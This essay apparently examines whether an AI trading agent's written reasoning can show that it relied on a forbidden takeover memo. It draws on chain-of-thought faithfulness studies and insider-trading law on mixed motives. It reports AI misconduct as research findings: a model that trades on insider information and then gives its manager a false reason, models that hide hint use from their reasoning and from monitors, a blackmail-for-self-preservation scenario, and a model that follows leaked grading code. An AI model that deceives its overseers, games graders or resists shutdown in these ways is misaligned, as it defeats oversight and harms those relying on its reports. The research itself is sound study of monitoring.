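In one run, Llama wrote in its private reasoning that it had decided "based on insider information from Sally", then told the manager that it had made the purchase because of market trends and technical indicators. A firm that kept the report and the reply but not the private reasoning would have had only the false explanation.

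Hard tasks give a model another reason to write down what it is doing. It can compute only so much while producing one token, so it has to write out the intermediate steps of a long calculation and read them back. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, published in 2025 by a group that evaluates AI models, tested how much this written reasoning reveals. METR gave three models maths problems that they could not solve, each with a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others took work to use, such as an email exchange from which the model had to solve a puzzle about pasta and add four. When a model could not use the clue without written reasoning, it almost always showed its working or mentioned the clue. A model plausibly did neither in only three of 21,272 such runs.

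METR also had a second model read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judge whether the first model had used one. This detector caught 99.3% of clue use and wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine solutions. It did almost as well with clues that stated the answer outright, even though the models often failed to acknowledge those. METR had to push the models to use the clues at all, which made the prompts rather unnatural.

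The Larkfield memo is an easy clue. A model needs no written steps to see that a share will probably rise if a bidder is about to offer 30% more for it, so METR's result for hard clues does not apply. METR's detector also had an advantage, because a correct answer to a very hard maths problem looks odd without a valid derivation, whereas a purchase after good results looks normal. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) reports this difference in very small models trained to follow hints. Reading the reasoning helped to detect hint use in maths, but less so in commonsense questions, where many arguments can support the same answer.

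### The hint experiment

It is easiest to study whether a model leaves an influence out of its stated reasons when researchers know what influenced the answer. In the standard experiment, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a particular option. Researchers keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted option and count how often its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

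Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested models with six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Anthropic also found that when reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, led a model to exploit hints more, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. A firm that trained its trading agent on profits alone might get a similar effect.

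In March 2026, Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was a claim that the answer came from "unauthorized access" to the answer key, so it is the closest to the Larkfield memo. The table covers the five hints that added text to the question.

| Source of the hinted answer | Answers that moved to the hint | Share of those where the reasoning acknowledged the hint |
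|---|---:|---:|
| Unauthorized access to the answer key | 54% | 79% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 47% | 78% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 34% | 54% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 26% | 70% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 11% | 36% |

The middle column shows Young's case counts divided by the 5,976 runs for each hint. Young ranks the professor's opinion ahead of the grader, which seems inconsistent with the counts.

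Models followed the improperly obtained answer more than any other hint, and were most open about using it. They still left it unacknowledged roughly 670 times, about a fifth of the cases where it changed their answer. Some answers would have changed on a second attempt without any hint, and a model reasoning honestly would not credit the hint for those changes. This probably matters most for the last row, where few answers changed.

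The rates also vary widely between models and between studies. Acknowledgement ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear link to model size. DeepSeek-R1 reached 75%, almost twice Anthropic's figure for it. Young's hints were blunter than Anthropic's, and the one about unauthorized access included an instruction to use the information. The provider may also have updated the model, and the two studies judged acknowledgements slightly differently.

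### Correct hints and newer models

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* tested 30 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and several Gemini models, and found that all of them still followed hints. An automated research system at Redwood Research carried out the study under human direction. Claude Fable 5 followed wrong hints more often than any other Claude model in the study. The GPT-5.6 models followed them at some of the highest rates overall and rarely acknowledged them. These results conflict with 2025 reports on several new Claude models, in which Anthropic wrote that the models no longer followed hints often enough for the test to be useful.

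That last result is hard to interpret, because customers see only a summary of many newer commercial models' reasoning. The summary may have left out an acknowledgement that appeared in the full reasoning. An investigator with only a summary of the Larkfield reasoning would have the same problem.

The finding that matters most for Larkfield is that all 30 models acknowledged a hint less often when it was right than when it was wrong, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because a model sometimes solves the question by itself on a second attempt. Leaving out the questions that a model ever got right unaided reduced the gap to 19 points, but every model still showed one. Young cites a larger difference from a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

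A takeover memo is like a correct hint because it points to a profitable purchase that the public documents also support. The agent can write a sound argument from those documents without mentioning the memo. When a hint is wrong, a model has no sound argument for its answer, so it may have to cite the hint to explain it.

Whether the firm finds a mention of the memo also depends on which of the agent's text it kept. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint changed a model's answer. The model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, and in neither its reasoning nor its answer in 11.8%. If the Larkfield firm had saved only the agent's final messages, it would probably find no mention of the memo even if the agent had used it.

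### Information that arrives through a tool

In most hint experiments the hint is part of the user's message, but the Larkfield agent found the memo through a search. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether the hint's source matters. They asked 15 open models about contested matters, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and included evidence of the user's views. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, and was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history. They then counted how often a model that followed the user's views had stated in its reasoning that it would do so. Mentioning the views without stating this did not count.

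All 15 models stated this decision less often when the same text arrived through a tool, with drops of 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material. The Larkfield memo has both features, because it came from a search and did not tell the agent to buy anything. However, the user's views were not forbidden information, and Young's results suggest that models may be more open about hints that break a rule.

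Instructions did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues compared how often models silently followed the views when they appeared in tool results and when they appeared in user messages. Telling the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information shrank the difference for seven models and increased it for four. For some of the seven, it shrank mainly because the models became less open about what the user had written. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 points.

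The reasoning also did little to help an automated monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, judge whether a model had fitted its answer to the user's views. Access to the reasoning improved the monitor's judgements slightly when the views were in the user's message, but not detectably when they came through a tool.

### What the agent's silence is worth

Rates from quizzes are a poor guide to how the Larkfield agent reports its reasons, but the firm can learn more from its own reruns. If the memo never deters a purchase, about 54 of the 124 purchases in the runs with the memo depended on it. Suppose the agent cited the takeover as a reason to buy in 30 of those 124 runs and did not mention the memo in the other 94.

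If all 30 of those purchases depended on the memo, then the 94 silent purchases include 24 that also did. The original purchase was silent too, so the chance that it depended on the memo is 24 ÷ 94, or about 26%, down from 44% before anyone read the reasoning. The silence is some evidence that the original purchase didn't depend on the memo, but not enough to clear the agent.

But some of the 30 purchases might have happened without the memo, despite what the agent wrote. More of the 54 purchases that depended on the memo would then be among the 94 runs in which the agent didn't mention it. If all 54 were, the chance would rise to 54 ÷ 94, or about 57%. If the agent had not mentioned the memo in any of the 124 runs, its silence in the original run would carry no information, and the chance would stay at 44%. The value of silence therefore depends on how often the agent mentions the memo and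 whether those mentions are accurate. All these figures have sampling error.

### From a mention to use

The agent may mention the memo only when listing what the search returned. In Young's study, one method searched the reasoning for words such as "professor" and used a panel of models to check the cases that had none. It found an acknowledgement in 97% of the cases where the professor's opinion had changed the answer. A stricter judge, which checked whether the reasoning depended on that opinion, found one in only 54%.

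Even a clear statement of a motive can be wrong about what caused the action. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which an office agent learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the agent that afternoon. Some models threaten to reveal the affair. Their reasoning can include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take as the motive.

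The researchers took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four models. For each sentence of the reasoning, they cut the text just before it and had the model continue 100 times, to see what happens when the model writes something else at that point. However, the model may express the same idea a few sentences later, in which case the cut removes very little. So whenever the idea returned, they cut the text again at that point and sampled a new continuation, until the idea was gone from the whole text. They call the number of cuts this takes the sentence's resilience. They then compared the outcomes of runs with and without the idea.

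Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four cuts, fewer than any other kind of sentence needed. Removing them had almost no effect on the decision. The KL divergence between the outcomes was only about 0.001 to 0.003, where zero means no difference. For a yes-or-no decision, 0.003 is roughly the difference between a 50% and a 54% chance. Removing sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive a threat, had a larger effect.

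Macar and colleagues do not claim to have shown that self-preservation played no part. The emails about the shutdown stayed in the context throughout, so they could have affected the decision whether or not the model wrote about its survival. Likewise, removing a sentence about the takeover from the Larkfield agent's reasoning would test only whether that sentence affected the decision, not whether the memo did.

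The investigator should also let the model write the replacement text. When Macar and colleagues inserted their own sentences to discourage blackmail, those sentences had almost no effect. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had written at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for these tests. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people the reasoning that two models had written for simple maths problems. For a given sentence, participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences it depended on, meaning that removing the earlier sentence would change it. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Explaining a purchase is a different task and may be easier, but an expert witness who claims to know from the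 text alone which remark led to the purchase deserves some scepticism.

Suppose the Larkfield agent had written that the announcement in two weeks made this a good time to buy. Only the memo gives that date, so the sentence would be good evidence that the memo had entered the agent's reasoning, not just that the agent had been exposed to it. It would probably also be strong evidence that the memo was a significant factor, as *Smith* requires. It would not show that the agent would not have bought without the memo. A sentence noting only that the search had returned a confidential memo would add almost nothing to the log.

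### Influence without a mention

Information can also influence reasoning that never mentions it. Macar and colleagues tested this by moving reasoning from one prompt to another. They gave a small DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions where the hint clearly made the model give that answer more often, and for each they picked a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

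They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first sentence of that reasoning and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The more of that reasoning the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for the change.

This result is a little weaker than it looks, because the researchers had selected reasoning that ended at the hinted answer, and any argument for an answer tends to make a model more likely to give it. A better comparison would use reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. Their other evidence avoids this problem because it covers all the reasoning they collected. The model wrote "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, 30% less often when it had a hint. Macar and colleagues describe this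 as "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices and no single sentence has to be a lie.

They found a similar pattern in hiring, where models almost never mention an applicant's ethnicity or sex as a reason. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in the name. In its reasoning, it raised different permitted points for different names, such as whether the candidate was overqualified. On average, these differences accounted for about 78% of the gap in decisions between Black women and white men, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. This may help explain why the loan model that Arcuschin and colleagues tested so rarely cited religion when it had changed the model's decision.

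For a fairer version of the experiment, the Larkfield firm could take the reasoning from all 200 runs with the memo, whatever the agent decided, put each piece in a context where control text replaces the memo, and let the agent finish. The agent should then buy about 62% of the time if the reasoning carries the memo's whole effect, and about 35% of the time if it carries none. The firm would need to analyse the runs that mention the takeover separately, because their reasoning puts the secret back into the context.

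If the rate stayed high among the runs that never mention the takeover, the memo would be influencing the decision through the agent's arguments about results and valuation. The original page of reasoning could then make a good case for buying even if the agent wrote it partly because of the memo.

### Asking the agent, and believing its denials

If the investigator asks the agent whether the memo influenced it, the model will write its answer after reading the log, and may have little more evidence than any other reader of that log.

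Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether models disclose the reasons they act on by planting a reason in the model's own reasoning. Three open models almost always included Einstein when asked to list the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The researchers planted the thought that the model should avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and the models usually left him out. They then asked why Einstein was missing. Across 50 questions like this, the three models disclosed the planted reason in 14%, 35% and 71% of replies. When the planted reason was outrageous, such as hatred of humans, they disclosed it in only 1% to 18% of replies. When they didn't disclose the reason, they tended to give unrelated explanations, such as wanting a range of fields. The planted reasons were artificial,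 but the models had just acted on them.

In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (November 2026) asked models more directly about their own inputs. They removed one word at a time from the text before a given point and recorded when this changed the word the model was most likely to write next. In one example, deleting "and" changed the next word from "complete" to "significant". They then asked the same model whether deleting a given word would make a difference. Depending on the model and the task, it wrongly answered no for 11% to 80% of the words whose deletion had changed the next word. For words in the question whose removal clearly changed the probability of the whole response, the error rate was 9% to 68%.

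The four models were fairly small, and swapping one adjective for another rarely changes a decision. But people who reviewed a sample of the words the model had dismissed agreed that 87% were superfluous. The model seems to have answered as a sensible reader would, by judging which words ought to matter. An agent could make the same mistake about the Larkfield memo. Its page of reasoning makes a reasonable case without the memo, so a sensible reader might conclude that the memo made no difference.

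An agent's denial is not much more reliable when the agent writes it before acting. In an example from *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose how doctors should respond to a competent patient who refuses insulin. The prompt contained leaked grading code that accepted only option B. In its reasoning, the model wrote "I shouldn't rely on that", argued at length for option C and settled on C, but it then answered B.

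If the Larkfield agent had written that it would disregard the memo, the firm could conclude that the agent had noticed the memo and recognised the rule, but not that it had obeyed the rule. Likewise, the instruction to keep a secret word out of a story did not stop the word from shaping the story. The agent's statement would be somewhat stronger evidence if, in the reruns, the agent bought no more often after writing it than it did with control text.

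Courts face a similar difficulty with traders' explanations. Pegram's explanation carried weight largely because evidence from other people showed what he had done before the board meeting, and even then the court left the question to a jury.

Courts have less reason to trust an agent's account than a person's. A trader's admission is persuasive because people seldom invent confessions that could send them to prison, but an agent risks nothing by admitting that it used a forbidden memo. An agent's false denial is also weaker evidence of guilt than a trader's lie, because it may be an honest mistake.

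The closest equivalent to Pegram's earlier conversation with his broker would be a plan to buy Larkfield shares that the agent wrote before its search returned the memo, but the firm has no such plan.

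## When permitted information would have led to the same decision

Even without an earlier plan, the firm can argue that public information alone would have led the agent to buy. Legal standards differ most on cases where that is true.

A variation on the Larkfield case shows why. The quarterly results are ordinary, and neither analyst recommends the share. But that morning Larkfield published a filing about a large new contract, and the agent's search returned it together with the memo. The investigator runs the agent 200 times in each of four conditions, replacing any missing document with control text.

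| Documents in the agent's context | Runs that end in a purchase |
|---|---:|
| Memo and filing | 90% |
| Memo only | 87% |
| Filing only | 88% |
| Neither | 10% |

Either document alone makes a purchase very likely, and having both makes it barely more likely. This is overdetermination, where two or more reasons were each enough to produce the same action. In *Who Cares About the Cult of Ptolemy?*, Verstein (2018) illustrates it with a scale on which a motive of strength 1 is just enough to make someone act. A person with motives of 1.3 and 1.1 would have acted on either alone, though one was stronger. Verstein uses the numbers only to map the possibilities and does not assume that anyone can measure motives so precisely.

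### Four standards for mixed reasons

Verstein (2018), in *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives*, surveyed fields from income tax to employment law and found that nearly all of them use one of four standards. For forbidden information, they would work like this:

- Any contribution: the decision is a violation if the information played any part in it.
- But-for cause: it is a violation only if the decision would have been different without the information.
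- Primary motive: it is a violation only if the information was a stronger reason than the permitted ones.
- Sole motive: it is a violation only if the information was the only reason.

The choice of rule can decide a case. Verstein gives the example of a boss who fires someone partly for absenteeism and partly out of prejudice. In the US, the boss loses if the prejudice was about race, but can win if it was about age or disability. Courts have applied three different rules to the question of whether prosecutors may reject a juror partly because of race or sex.

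According to *Making Too Much of Too Little?*, under the rule for race, even a small amount of bias in the decision is in theory enough for a violation, but the employer can limit what the employee recovers by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Employees still win less often than one would expect under such a generous rule.

Insider-trading law is unsettled on this question. Verstein (2021), in *Mixed Motives Insider Trading*, treats *Teicher* as an any-contribution rule and *Smith* as a but-for rule, though he admits that the words "significant factor" in *Smith* could support a comparison of motives instead. Under the SEC's awareness standard, the trader's reasons don't matter. But Horwich points out that the SEC described the exceptions as covering trades in which the inside information "was not a factor", which sounds more like the any-contribution standard.

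### The case against the but-for test

The but-for test compares the agent's 90% purchase rate with both documents to its 88% rate with the filing alone. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 8. Reliably detecting a true 2-point effect would require roughly 3,800 runs per condition. If the measured rates are accurate, the probability of necessity is between 2% and 13%, so the agent would very probably have bought without the memo.

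Removing the filing instead lowers the rate by only 3 points. Removing either document alone therefore has little effect, but removing both lowers the rate by 80 points. The firm can reply that its agent was entitled to read the filing, so the fair comparison is with an agent that had the filing but not the memo.

Verstein (*The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence*, 2018) calls the wide acceptance of the but-for standard the most important failure in this area of law. His argument about insider trading starts from what he calls the equal profits principle, under which two traders who differ only in that one knows a secret should expect the same profits.

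The but-for test violates this principle because a trader can profit from a secret by not trading. Suppose the Larkfield agent often finds deal memos. When a memo agrees with the public documents, the agent buys, and the purchase passes the but-for test because the agent would have made it anyway. When a memo contradicts the public documents, the agent drops the purchase, which US insider-trading law generally allows. The fund avoids some of its worst trades, even though it would have made all its remaining trades without the memos.

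Verstein works this out with a simple model of a trader who has one lawful reason to trade and one secret. The lawful reason is either personal, such as a need for cash, or the product of research. The reason and the secret can each favour buying or selling, and either can be the stronger, which gives eight combinations. Verstein assigns each combination a payoff, weighted by how often it would occur, and for each rule adds up the payoffs of a trader who obeys it.

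| Rule the trader follows | Total with a personal reason | Total with lawful research |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ignore the secret completely (the benchmark) | $0 | $60 |
| But-for test | $20 | $68 |
| Awareness standard | −$10 | $8 |
| Primary-motive test | $0 | $38 |

(Verstein's summary table has −$10 for the awareness standard with lawful research, but his detailed figures add up to $8.)

Only the primary-motive test matches the benchmark for traders with personal reasons. The awareness standard costs them money because it blocks every trade that the secret information supports, including those they had good reasons to make.

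The Larkfield agent belongs in the last column, since it trades on research. The but-for test misses the benchmark there by only $8, compared with $22 for the primary-motive test. Verstein answers that the exact amounts depend on assumptions that are hard to check, and that it is worse to let traders profit from secrets than to cost them some lawful profits. If trading on secrets is profitable, whole hedge funds might specialise in finding lawful reasons for the same trades. This worry seems more serious for AI agents, which can produce such reasons in minutes.

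Verstein also thinks that the but-for test makes trades too easy to excuse. In late 2001, the drug company ImClone learned that US regulators would reject its most important drug. The businesswoman Martha Stewart sold her ImClone shares after a tip, and said she had long planned to sell if the price fell below $60. The shares lost about 90% of their value once the news was public. No court convicted Stewart of insider trading, and she may not have breached any duty, but Verstein uses the facts as an illustration. A but-for test would excuse a trade on an enormous secret if the trader also had a modest reason that would have been enough by itself, while a primary-motive test would excuse it only if that reason outweighed the secret.

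### Replies to Verstein

Zachary Gubler takes the opposite position in the title of his reply, *Why Mixed Motives Shouldn't Really Matter in Insider Trading Law*, which appeared in January 2022 among the responses in Iowa Law Review's Volume 107.

Horwich describes an argument by the legal scholar Donna Nagy that reaches a similar conclusion from the trader's duty. Nagy argues that directors, officers and controlling shareholders must tell shareholders what they know before trading with them. If they trade in silence, they breach that duty whatever their motives. Other traders owe shareholders no such duty merely because of their position, so Nagy thinks their silence is deceptive only if they use the secret. On this view, mixed motives would still matter for the investment firm, which is an outsider to Larkfield, but not for Larkfield's chief executive.

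Mixed motives would also matter less if inside information nearly always outweighed other reasons. Jesse Fried, another legal scholar, assumed that traders always follow their inside information, and concluded that the awareness standard already equalises profits. Verstein objects that this assumption excludes the hard cases. It is fairly plausible for a memo forecasting a 30% gain within two weeks, but much less so for a slightly disappointing sales figure.

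In his reply to Verstein on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Miller relies on companies' strict trading policies and objects to making courts decide which motive was primary. Verstein had already considered such policies. Netflix, for example, bars employees from trading except in set periods or with specific permission. But companies write these policies knowing that the SEC favours an awareness standard, so the policies may partly reflect the law rather than the companies' own preferences.

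Miller's objection is weaker when the decision maker is an agent the firm can rerun. Still, 800 runs take far more work than checking a log, and they do not show which document was the stronger reason.

### Testing which reason was stronger

Once a document is enough to make the agent buy in nearly every run, making it more persuasive can hardly raise the purchase rate. The similar rates of 87% and 88% therefore don't show that the two documents were about equally strong reasons. A motive of strength 3 could produce almost the same rate as one of strength 1.3.

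Verstein suggests that jurors could imagine the secret reversed. If the trader bought knowing that profits would be higher than expected, jurors would ask whether the trader would still have bought after learning that profits would be lower. If so, the lawful motive was the stronger one. An investigator can test an agent the same way by giving it a memo that says the opposite of the forbidden one. A reversed memo exaggerates the effect of the forbidden information in a but-for test, but it suits the primary-motive test, which depends on which reason determines the decision when the two conflict.

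However, the method can be too harsh. Suppose motives add up and the trader acts only if their total is at least 1. A lawful motive of 1.1 is stronger than a motive of 0.5 from the secret. But reversing the secret changes its 0.5 to −0.5, which lowers the total to 0.6. The trader then does not act, so the test wrongly classifies the secret as the primary motive.

Reversing each document in turn avoids this mistake. Suppose the Larkfield agent buys in 24% of runs with the real filing and an unfavourable memo, and in 71% with the real memo and an unfavourable filing. That would be good evidence that the memo is usually the stronger reason for this agent. But the unfavourable versions have to be as strong as the originals. A memo about a 30% gain needs a counterpart about a similar loss, and the reversed filing might report the cancellation of a contract of the same size. If the unfavourable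 memo is much more alarming than the unfavourable filing, the memo will look like the primary motive.

Verstein believes that jurors find it easier to compare two motives than to work out what a trader would otherwise have done. For example, they might see many emails about one motive and none about the other. With an agent, comparing motives is probably the harder task, because the amount it writes about each reason is poor evidence of that reason's strength, while reruns show fairly directly what it would otherwise have done.

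### Dividing the effect between the documents

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a joint effect among its causes. The investigator imagines adding the documents one at a time, records how much each one changes the purchase rate, and averages over every possible order. If the memo comes first, it raises the rate from 10% to 87%. If it comes after the filing, it raises the rate from 88% to 90%. So

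memo: ½ × [(87 − 10) + (90 − 88)] = 39.5 points

filing: ½ × [(88 − 10) + (90 − 87)] = 40.5 points

The two values add up to 80 points, the whole difference between having both documents and having neither. The one-point gap between them could easily be due to chance, because its standard error with 200 runs per condition is about 3 points.

Now suppose the memo identifies the target only as "the pump maker at Holmbridge", and a public directory shows that Larkfield is the only pump maker there. The agent needs both documents to learn that a bid for Larkfield is coming. The table compares this case with the one above.

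| | Memo and filing, each enough alone | Memo and directory, needed together |
|---|---:|---:|
| Purchase rate with both | 90% | 90% |
| Purchase rate with the memo only | 87% | 10% |
| Purchase rate with the public document only | 88% | 10% |
| Purchase rate with neither | 10% | 10% |
| Fall after removing the memo | 2 points | 80 points |
| Fall after removing the public document | 3 points | 80 points |
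| Shapley value of the memo | 39.5 points | 40 points |
| Shapley value of the public document | 40.5 points | 40 points |

When the agent needs both documents, removing either one eliminates the whole 80-point effect, so adding up the two removals gives 160 points, twice the real total. When either document alone is enough, single removals account for only 5 of the 80 points.

Shah tested the calculation on an artificial run that went wrong only if two particular steps both went wrong. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. The total was 0.909, against a true value of 0.91. The true value is consistent with each step going wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Each step's exact share would then be ½ × [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455, close to the estimates. Shah's method of redrawing one step at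 a time gave effects that added up to more than the true total.

Testing every combination of two documents takes four conditions, but ten documents would take 1,024. Shah's tool therefore samples some of the possible orders and pairs each with its reverse. It also runs the agent again whenever a combination repeats, because reusing the earlier result would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

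Shapley values are a poor basis for a verdict because a court that saw only those values could not tell the two cases in the table apart. The memo scores about 40 points in both, but the agent would very probably have bought without it in one case and almost certainly would not have in the other.

Averaging over the orders is also a convention. In the filing case, the memo would get 2 points if permitted documents always came first and 77 if forbidden documents did. There might be good legal reason to put the filing first, because the agent was free to use it, and that order gives the same result as the but-for test.

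The values also describe average effects across runs, not what caused the order in this run. The memo's share of the total is 39.5 ÷ 80, or 49%, but that is not a 49% chance that the memo led the agent to place the order. The four purchase rates could be the same whether the agent always acts on the memo or always acts on the filing when both documents are present.

A share like this would fit a rule that divides money instead of deciding guilt. Verstein mentions, without adopting it, a rule under which a trader with two equally strong motives would be liable for half of the profits. If the Larkfield purchase made $100,000, a rule based on Shapley values would take about $49,000. Courts do not currently divide profits this way, but they do something somewhat similar when they let employers reduce what they owe by proving that they would have made the same decision anyway.

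### Finding the reason for one purchase

The order of reading cannot show whether the agent relied on the memo here, because one search returned both documents. A plan recorded before exposure would be better evidence, as it was for Pegram. A firm's software could have the agent decide on an amount and a price from public sources, save that decision with a timestamp, and only then let the agent search internal folders. An order that matches the saved decision would be good evidence that the agent did not need the memo. But if the agent may still cancel, it can drop the purchases that secret documents warn against, and the fund would profit in the way Verstein describes. The firm would have to send the saved order regardless of what the agent read later, or at least count the cancellations.

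Describing the purchase more specifically, by its size or price limit, may also remove the overdetermination. The filing may be enough to make the agent buy some shares, but almost never to make it place the order it did.

Overdetermination also limits internal tests. If the investigator erases the takeover news from the model's activations, the filing can still lead to a purchase, just as it does when the memo is missing. Patching would show that the memo's activations can cause a purchase, but the 87% rate already shows that the memo can. To learn which document the agent acted on, the investigator would have to trace the computation in the recorded run from each document to the order and show that only one contributed. That may be possible in a small model with a simple task, but it would be much harder in a large model that wrote a page of reasoning based on both documents.

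### The verdict under each standard

The table applies each standard to the four purchase rates, assuming that the memo was material, the firm had a duty not to trade on it, and any required intent was present.

| Standard | Most relevant evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness (Rule 10b5-1) | The log shows the memo in the context | Violation |
| Any contribution | The memo alone raises the rate from 10% to 87% | Probably a violation, though the rates do not prove that the memo contributed to this purchase |
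| Any contribution with limited remedies (the US rule on race at work, by analogy) | The same, plus the 88% rate without the memo | Probably a violation, but the firm pays less |
| Significant factor (*Smith*) | A 77-point effect without the filing and a 2-point effect with it | A jury could decide either way |
| Presumption of use (*Adler* and EU law) | The 88% rate without the memo | The firm probably wins if it only has to show that the agent would have bought anyway, and may lose if it has to show that the memo played no part |
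| But-for cause | 90% with the memo, 88% without it | No violation |
| Primary motive | 87% with the memo alone, 88% with the filing alone | Undecided without runs in which the documents conflict |
| Sole motive | The filing alone gives 88% | Probably no violation, unless the agent ignored the filing |

More runs would make the rates more precise, and conflicting documents might settle the row on primary motive. No experiment can show which row the law should adopt, because that depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to take away unfair gains, it matters a great deal that the agent would have bought anyway. But if it is meant to protect the bidder's confidence, the firm may have broken its promise as soon as the memo played any part in the decision, even if the memo changed nothing. Verstein notes that motives may also matter legally because bad ones reveal bad character. That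 reason is hard to apply to an agent, but it could apply to people who knew about the misfiled memos and left them in the folder.
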